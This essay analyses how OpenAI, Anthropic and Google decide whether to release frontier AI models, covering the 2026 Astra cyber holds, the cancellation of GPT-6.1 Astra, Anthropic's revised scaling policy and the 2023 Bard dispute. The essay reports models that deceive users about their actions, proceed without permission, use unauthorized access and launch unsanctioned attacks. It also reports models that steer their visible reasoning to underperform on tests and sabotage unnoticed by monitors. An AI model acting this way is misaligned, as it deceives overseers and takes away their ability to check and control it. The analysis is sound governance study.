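On the evening of August 6, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model reaches the threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

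Because of the words "cannot rule out", OpenAI began tightening security at once and paused any internal work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. It did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until September 1. If its reviewers had needed to prove this first, work on the model could have continued under the old controls for another 25 days.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that OpenAI could be the first frontier developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. OpenAI's own framework required the slowdown. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

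By the end of August, OpenAI had several holds in place, some because of Hugging Face and others because of Astra:

| What OpenAI held back | When it let the work continue |
|---|---|
| Frontier models that could run code or reach the internet in research clusters | Job by job, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| Astra work that fell short of the stricter security requirements | As each job moved to a more secure environment |
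| A large training run for future versions of Astra | August 28, under new safety and security requirements |
| Public release of Astra | September 3, with new safeguards |

The public can't tell how long the last of these holds delayed Astra, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. It released the model 27 days after its first warning. That is a short time to build and test new protections, although some of the work had begun after the Hugging Face incident. On September 1 the company was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs.

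### The evidence for releasing it

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, explained why the company now considered the model Critical. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by human experts, it also escaped from a well-protected browser and took control of the computer the browser was running on.

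OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough for release. In one set of tests, where people or programs tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would still have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses separate software to detect and block misuse.

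The company also limited who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities, starting with a small group of testers and later expanding access for defensive work, much as a bank might approve a model for some uses and forbid others. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work to fix security flaws.

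The Hugging Face incident had shown that a model could attack someone without a malicious user, so OpenAI built a test based on it. OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the same cyber evaluation and left tempting security weaknesses in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to get into those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never tried to.

### An alignment test that can block internal use

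OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview* (2026) also describes a new "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". A model now has to pass tests of alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend, before OpenAI's own staff can use it. This puts a release gate at the stage where the risk of an internal accident begins. In April 2025, the company had used its deception tests mainly to track progress. The overview doesn't specify who sets the pass mark for the new tests or who may grant an exception.

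The evidence on Astra's safety at launch was mixed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI was relying on those monitors as a second layer of protection in case the model misbehaved. It released Astra anyway, partly because the model evaded the monitors mostly when told to and was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

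Within a month, an outside test cast doubt on that second reason. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a report in which the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive software developers, argued against accurate security reviews from fake accounts, and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. The model often appeared to know that it was in a simulation, so it might behave better in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for this kind of testing, still found the results concerning because the model was unsure whether it was in a simulation and attacked anyway, including targets it had called real.

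OpenAI's tests and the institute's covered different situations, so both sets of results can be correct. But Astra passed a test modeled on the company's last accident and then did badly on one OpenAI hadn't designed. Reviewers with the power to block a model will still let a dangerous one through if it behaves well in the situations they thought to test.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, the day the institute published its report, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

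*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas and was not reliable enough to release safely. It was more deceptive, as it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

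The two faults are worse together than separately. Suppose someone asks the model to fix a billing program, and the model lacks access to a file it needs. It uses a password it was never supposed to have, fixes the program, and reports that everything went smoothly. The user could change the password and check for damage if the model admitted what it did, but because the model conceals it, the user doesn't know that anything needs checking.

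Zeff reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help. This ability may come partly from the trait that worried the reviewers, since a model that seldom stops to ask permission will finish more tasks on its own. If so, the reviewers were objecting to something close to what the company wanted to sell, which is much harder than objecting to an obvious defect.

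A regression like this can also be hard to prove. Suppose the old model misreports its actions in 2% of tasks and the new one in 3%. If reviewers test each model on 1,000 tasks, they would expect about 20 misreports from the old model and 30 from the new one, and a launch manager could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. With 5,000 tasks each, the expected counts are 100 and 150, and chance would rarely produce so large a gap. Reviewers who want to block a launch over a small but real decline therefore need enough time and computing power to run the larger test.

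### Delayed or scrapped

News outlets described the decision differently. Zeff wrote that OpenAI was "scrapping" the release, and Deccan Chronicle ran the headline *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* suggested a pause, and Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, expected delays.

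OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra as a product, but Jackson reports that the company planned to keep using the same base model for later versions while it worked on the safety problems. Customers lost that version and had to wait longer for the improvements. When a bank's validators reject a model, its developers often do much the same, keeping the parts that work and submitting a new version.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. To judge whether OpenAI held it to the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed, outsiders would need comparable test results for the two models.

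### Publicity, computing shortages and commercial cost

The cancellation may not have been much of a sacrifice. OpenAI kept the base model and had a successor on sale less than two months later. It may also have had less to gain than usual from an October launch. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted earlier in September that Sam Altman was discussing a voluntary safety pause with rival developers just as OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Demand for Astra had strained its computing capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product that would attract more.

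Jackson also expected people to dismiss the cancellation as publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive. But he thought many people in the industry were sincerely worried, and he pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk about unsafe models. Some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. The timing was also awkward, because the news came a day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual conference for presenting its products to developers.

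The publicity explanation also seems weak because OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra misled users about its own work, an unattractive quality in a product it wants businesses to trust. It could have boasted about a model's dangerous power, as it arguably did when it described Astra's cyber abilities. The commercial cost was probably real but modest, which is easier for executives to accept than a year's delay.

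The timing also helped the reviewers. OpenAI had spent the summer dealing with reports of AI agents attacking outside organizations, and Jackson criticized the company for apparently waiting weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Another incident, this time with a model that its own staff had warned about, would have been very damaging. Executives therefore had business reasons to listen in September 2026 that they may not have in a quieter year.

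### Whether reviewers could have forced either decision

Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and Jain explained the decision to the press, but that does not show that she made it. It is also unclear who made the Astra decision. OpenAI wrote on August 7 that the evidence had "led us to conclude" that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, but did not say who "us" was. In its four posts about Astra that August and September, the company mentioned neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee.

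If Altman had wanted to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October despite the test results, Jain could have objected and the Safety Advisory Group could have recommended against it, but OpenAI's leaders are allowed to reject the group's recommendations. A reviewer could then have blocked the launch only by persuading the directors' committee to stop it before the model went public.

The reviewers had a stronger position in August because the Preparedness Framework attached consequences to their finding. Once OpenAI accepted that Astra might be Critical, an executive who wanted to proceed as before would have had to dispute the finding or openly break the company's published policy. The framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity does not measure whether a model is honest about its work, so an executive could have argued for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra because it was only slightly worse than its predecessor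 and customers would value its other improvements. The cancellation is therefore more impressive as a choice by management, but weaker evidence that reviewers had the power to insist on it.

In 2011, the bank regulators asked whether a reviewer's findings had led to real changes. GPT-6.1 Astra would count in OpenAI's favor on that test, because the company gave up a launch it wanted after its reviewers found a problem. But the regulators looked for a pattern of such cases, and this one involved no known disagreement between the reviewers and management.

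Outsiders have since begun to examine the tests behind these decisions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organization Transluce, describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and study how well the company's alignment tests capture deception and other misbehavior. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the project and its three companion assessments but argued that they fell short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Better tests would make a reviewer's objection harder to dismiss, but they would not show how executives respond to it. OpenAI could show this by publishing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation for each model and whether executives followed it.

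## Anthropic: the officer, the board and the trust

At OpenAI, the committee that studies the test results most closely can only advise. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives one staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a formal part in the decision. The officer and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, together approve the company's risk assessments. Above them is the board of directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, has the right to choose most of the board's members.

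In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. That promise had given the officer the strongest grounds for stopping a model.

### Who approves a release

Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023 and has revised it many times. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8, 2026. Under it, the officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against the policy, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. The officer also decides what the policy means where it is unclear.

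The company publishes its risk assessments in Risk Reports every three to six months. Internal experts write a draft, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and about any resulting plans to train or release models.

The policy doesn't cover what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Taken literally, it requires both to approve, so the officer could stop a release by refusing to sign. But nothing in the policy prevents the chief executive from replacing the officer with someone more willing to approve. After its 2012 trading loss, JPMorgan dealt with this problem by giving the directors' risk committee a say in whether the bank could fire its chief risk officer. Anthropic could do the same by adding a sentence to its policy.

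Risk Reports also aren't timed to releases. If Anthropic publishes one in March and releases a far more capable model in April, it has to publish a separate analysis of that model. If only its own staff are using the model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Staff could therefore use a risky model for weeks before outsiders read about it.

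### What the directors and trustees can do

The board and the trust normally receive a Risk Report after the chief executive and the officer approve it. They also get the internal feedback, so they can see whether staff disagreed. OpenAI's directors in 2022 and 2023 would have benefited from something similar. But Anthropic doesn't have to wait for a reply, so the feedback can arrive too late to affect a launch.

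An exception applies when Anthropic argues that releasing a model would add little danger because a rival already sells one that is just as dangerous. It might argue this about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. If this kind of argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. In effect, each has a veto over an argument that almost any developer could use to excuse almost any release. This safeguard is weakened because someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the officer makes the judgment calls about what the policy means.

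The trust gained some powers in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the reviewers and brief it regularly. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements with the company. Anthropic sends them the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and asks for comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust look at a report, and that it may require this later.

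An outside review is compulsory only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. For example, if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by nine in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81 in the same time.

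In July, Anthropic clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI was greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down, so that overall progress stayed constant. It reasoned that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement. That is sensible to measure, but the clarification also makes a compulsory outside review less likely. The chief executive and the officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, which can't block them.

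### How staff report a breach

Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients who include the officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one recipient must be a director. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must be told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic also promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. In March 2026 it published an updated procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic, 2026).

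These are good protections, but they cover only breaches. An employee who thinks a model is dangerous even though the company has followed every rule can't use this channel, and can only raise the concern as feedback on the next Risk Report. Such cases will be more common if the policy leaves more to judgment.

The company has admitted to small breaches. In 2024, when it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the risk had been minimal and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that teams would not have to rush. An outside firm now checks about once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

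### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. The commitment was never absolute. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to reduce the risk by other means if it could not immediately implement the stricter safeguards it needed.

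Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic said the overall danger depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, it argued, those companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It told Business Insider that "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation had also influenced the decision (quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*).

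Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses the threshold for automated research if either of two conditions holds. The first is that it has a clear lead and strong evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is that it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have adequate safeguards and its own are worse. Otherwise it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

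Neither commitment would do much to restrain Anthropic in a close race. Suppose the officer finds the safeguards on such a model inadequate, and a rival with poor safeguards is three months behind. In that case Anthropic doesn't have a secure lead, and not all its competitors are careful, so neither commitment applies. The officer can still refuse to approve the release, but has to persuade the chief executive that the risks outweigh the benefits. Under the original policy, the officer could have pointed out that the company had already promised to stop.

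The change divided people who follow the company closely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the change noted that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had explicitly warned that it might if other developers didn't make similar ones. The employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A critic who commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The critic's account is hard to check, but the employee's admission makes it more believable.

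In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and relying on arguments that it itself finds reasonable. He still thought withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than quietly breaking it later or changing the policy just before a release.

A promise to stop unilaterally puts a company at a disadvantage, and a company that expects to break it should probably withdraw it. But the promise was most useful to reviewers when competition was intense, because that is when managers most want to launch.

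### Decisions that went beyond the policy

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for accelerating AI research. It determined that the model had not, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the assessments were more subjective than it would have liked. It still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for any frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

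OpenAI was stricter with Astra that August, when "cannot rule out" was enough to trigger new restrictions. Anthropic in effect gave itself the benefit of the doubt about the threshold and did some of the extra work voluntarily. That was prudent, but the work depended on management choosing to do it.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and limited access to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

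The policy doesn't appear to have required this. Version 3.4 has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyberattacks, and the changes Anthropic logged between April and July don't include removing a cyberattack threshold. Management seems to have chosen caution itself, and there is no known sign that reviewers had to fight for it. If Amodei had wanted to sell the model to everyone, the officer or a reviewer who objected would probably have had no rule to cite.

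The policy also doesn't require a 24-hour review like the one Mythos Preview went through before staff could use it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on reviews before internal deployment, but a team under pressure could still shorten or skip one without committing a reportable breach.

### August 2026: a case for not pausing

In August, OpenAI paused some of its model work over safety concerns. A few days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic argued that these safeguards prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause.

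Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for that month breaks its case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does. Another is that Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model did. The case for safety in this scenario therefore depends more on the misalignment being absent than on the safeguards catching it.

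In a hypothetical case with a 2% chance of hidden misalignment and safeguards that have a 60% chance of preventing the resulting catastrophe, the remaining risk is 0.8%. If the chance of misalignment should have been estimated at 10%, the remaining risk is 4% with the same safeguards.

Anthropic reached "very unlikely" by combining weaker pieces of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggested that hidden misalignment was "unlikely", while a review of how it had trained the models suggested "somewhat unlikely". Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the pieces wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. But if models can recognize tests and behave well during them, both the latest results and much of what Anthropic thinks it knows about earlier models could be misleading. Anthropic listed this as a limitation of its assessment, and its testers had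 already found signs that Mythos Preview sometimes suspected it was being tested.

There was also evidence that the company's confidence was misplaced. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorized access during the company's own tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Axios notes that, unlike OpenAI's models, they had not technically escaped from their test environment. Still, Anthropic's case for continuing depended on people following the safeguards, and the person who connected the models to the internet had not followed them.

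*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that by October the testing organization METR had questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reports. It is harder to learn what the company's own reviewers thought. Anthropic sends their feedback to the board and the trust, and shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, but it doesn't promise to publish any disagreements. Until July it had promised to show the unredacted version to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this group because some information was very sensitive and the company was growing. The August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but this can't replace a skeptical colleague's review, because Claude is judging an argument for its own safety.

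### What the trust kept after the stock offering

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The offering could still have made it harder for reviewers to be heard, because shareholders can usually replace directors who cost them money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus, describes five classes of shares that largely prevent this.

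| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company whose initial members are the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
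| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters |

Public investors therefore can't remove the directors the trust has chosen, and the founders can outvote them on almost everything else. Selling more Class A shares doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1%. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), public investors gain real influence mainly if most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote. The founders' votes then generally follow those of the Class A shares.

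The trust's power is less direct than its majority suggests. Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a launch ten days away, they would normally have to persuade the directors to intervene, or replace them and hope the new ones act quickly. The trustees approve a risk decision themselves only through their veto over reports that rely on competitors' behavior.

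The trust had also not always used its power. In October 2026, before the offering, it was entitled to fill four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The trust had therefore given up its majority. If its three directors had voted against a release and the other three had voted for it, Amodei would have broken the tie as chief executive.

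Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. They could apparently do so by vote, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave to get their way against the board in 2023. This could protect the company from reckless trustees, but it also means the trust can't reliably restrain the founders when most of the staff agree with them.

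Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". One of its appointees is Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines (Anthropic). With that background, he knows what it is like to need an outsider's permission to sell a product, but he would still depend on Anthropic's experts to explain what an alignment test had found.

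The offering changed the financial pressures too. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares. That should make a short delay affordable. The company's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week, so if a six-week delay cost it 5% of its revenue over that period, it would lose roughly $390 million. But Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at around $800 billion, and a company that owes that much can't postpone its best products indefinitely. Even before the offering, some investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, according to a report by The Information that Axios cites.

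### The six-week delay

Anthropic activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy just before its initial public offering, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI development, accused the company of racing toward AI that can build itself.

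On November 30, less than two weeks after the offering, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026)). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a delay in training. The difference matters because staff can still use a model while its release is delayed, and could have weaker protections than the public would get.

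A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay is evidence against that, at least for short slowdowns. It also fits what Amodei wrote that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued that developers need to slow down enough to keep it safe.

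Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan also notes that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. One day's trading is weak evidence, since prices may have moved for other reasons, but reviewers can cite it to a manager who insists that shareholders would never accept a delay.

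It is unclear whether the Responsible Scaling Officer or anyone else demanded the delay. Amodei announced it and said he could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The delay resembles a hold, but it has a date instead of a clear condition. When OpenAI paused its work in August, its former director Helen Toner argued that a delay should be judged by whether it gives the developer enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not by its length. Anthropic could have applied that idea by withholding the model until the officer confirmed in writing that it had passed a named set of tests for unauthorized hacking.

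## Google, Meta and xAI: reviewers overruled, automated or few

OpenAI and Anthropic have published who advises on or approves a risky release. Google has a forum that approves its Gemini models, but the company discloses much less about how that forum works. The clearest evidence of what happens when Google's reviewers object comes from 2023, when two of them tried to stop the launch of its Bard chatbot. Reporters have described a plan at Meta to hand most product risk reviews to software, and have described xAI's safety team as having two or three people.

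### Bard and the deleted recommendation

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had no comparable consumer product. Its senior leaders declared a "code red" in December and became more willing to take risks. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report, draws on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. The employees said Google's leaders thought the public might forgive flaws in new products if the company called them "experiments".

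Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. That December Jen Gennai, who led the company's review team, Responsible Innovation, told her staff that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Products still needed 100% on child safety, but 80% or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. She suggested the lower pass mark because a competitor had moved first, though a mark below 100% can be sensible in itself, since no chatbot will ever be perfectly fair.

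Employees who tried Bard before its launch found serious faults. One wrote that Bard regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and another wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee posted an internal message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed it.

The following month, two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop the launch because they believed Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times report reprinted by Communications Today. The newspaper's sources said the reviewers had recommended waiting, and that Gennai had deleted this recommendation from their report and played down the risks. Bloomberg's sources also said she had overruled the evaluation. Google opened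 Bard to the public shortly afterwards and called it an experiment.

Gennai told the Times that the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to go ahead, because Bard was only an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in their report and added more risks to it. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

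These accounts conflict over whether Gennai made the report weaker or stronger, but they agree that two reviewers thought Google should wait and that their manager did not treat that view as part of the assessment she sent to her superiors.

Her rule has some merit, because reviewers who specialize in a product's dangers may know little about its benefits, and it is reasonable to make senior leaders take responsibility for the decision. But a list of risks is a poor substitute for a recommendation. If a report lists 12 risks, an executive can't tell whether the reviewers think the product is ready despite all of them or unfit for release because of one. Google could have avoided the dispute by sending the leaders both the reviewers' original report and Gennai's corrections, which would have shown where she and her staff disagreed.

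Some employees thought that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Bloomberg's report doesn't describe anyone Bard injured. As with OpenAI's rushed tests of GPT-4o, the episode is better evidence about the review than about how dangerous the product was.

Microsoft's reviewers had a similar experience with the chatbot in its Bing search engine. Ten months before the Bard dispute, ethicists and other employees warned in several documents that the technology behind a planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in February 2023, about six weeks before Bard. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) reported the next month that the company had cut staff who worked on such questions. Employees had raised their concerns early, when changing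 the plan would have been relatively easy, so a lack of time doesn't explain why the warnings failed to stop the launch.

### A team that had once blocked releases

Google set up Gennai's team in 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024), a WIRED article, reports that before Bard, the team had stopped the release of AI image generators and of voice software that people could have used to make deepfakes. Gennai, who founded the team, still led it when Bard came up for review, but Google's leaders wanted Bard more than they had wanted the earlier products.

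The team also could not require most product teams to consult it, although every project had to go through a privacy review. Bloomberg's sources described ethics reviews as almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions for research papers, Google Cloud products and sensitive areas such as biometrics. A voluntary review mostly reaches teams that already take the risks seriously. Employees responsible for safety also told Bloomberg they had been instructed not to obstruct or try to kill generative AI tools.

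The pace made careful review harder. Victor, in *Google’s ‘Wartime’ Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, reported that the legal review of a new Bard feature could take a single day, and that features that might once have taken a quarter to prepare took a week. Gennai's team had about 30 people and conducted more than 500 reviews in 2023. Even if each review needed only one person, everyone on the team, including its managers, would have had to take on a new one about every three weeks.

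The reviewers did affect details of the product. For instance, they prompted Google to limit Bard's use of personal pronouns so that people would be less likely to treat it as human. This would count as a change under the bank regulators' test of influence, but a minor one, because Google gave up little by making it.

Gennai left her role in January 2024, and Google split up the team. About 90% of its members moved to the trust and safety department, which fights abuse of Google's services. A company spokesperson said the change would strengthen their work by bringing it closer to established product reviews. By then, a council at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had taken over ethical reviews of the most advanced models.

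### Who approves a Gemini model

Google DeepMind now has a release gate for its models, the Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases" according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible AI. Google reviews the products built on those models separately. At least three other bodies deal with AI risk, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Body | Known members | Role |
|---|---|---|
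| Launch Review forum | Not listed in the 2026 report | Approves the release of models |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's chief operating officer was a co-chair in 2025 | Reviews ethics and safety assessments |
| AGI Safety Council | Led in 2025 by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Analyzes the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and recommends safety measures |
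| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board | Advises the board and management on long-term risks and opportunities |

Google DeepMind (2025) said the two safety councils work closely together. The AGI Futures Council brings directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, into discussions of AI safety, which could help a worried reviewer find a sympathetic director. But Google describes the council's role as offering "perspectives and recommendations", so reviewers cannot appeal a launch decision to it.

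The forum is therefore the body that matters most ten days before a launch, and Google reveals the least about it. In describing it, Google does not say whether safety staff have a vote, whether one objection can delay a model, or who can overrule a refusal. If eight of its ten members were responsible for shipping Gemini, its approval would mean something very different from the approval of ten independent reviewers. Google also does not report how often the forum has refused a model or attached conditions.

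Google publishes some of the evidence behind its decisions. When it launched Gemini 3, it released a report on how the model compared with the company's danger thresholds and why it had judged the model safe to deploy. It also gave the UK's AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from outside testers, including Apollo Research. Outsiders can therefore check Google's reasoning to some extent, but they would not normally learn from such a report that one of the company's reviewers had wanted to wait.

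### The gate in the Frontier Safety Framework

Google's safety framework has the same strength and weakness as its description of the forum. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model that has reached a danger threshold can go to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has determined that the remaining risk is acceptable. Release therefore requires explicit approval, not just a lack of objections. But Google doesn't identify the governance function, which could be the Launch Review forum, one of the councils or an executive.

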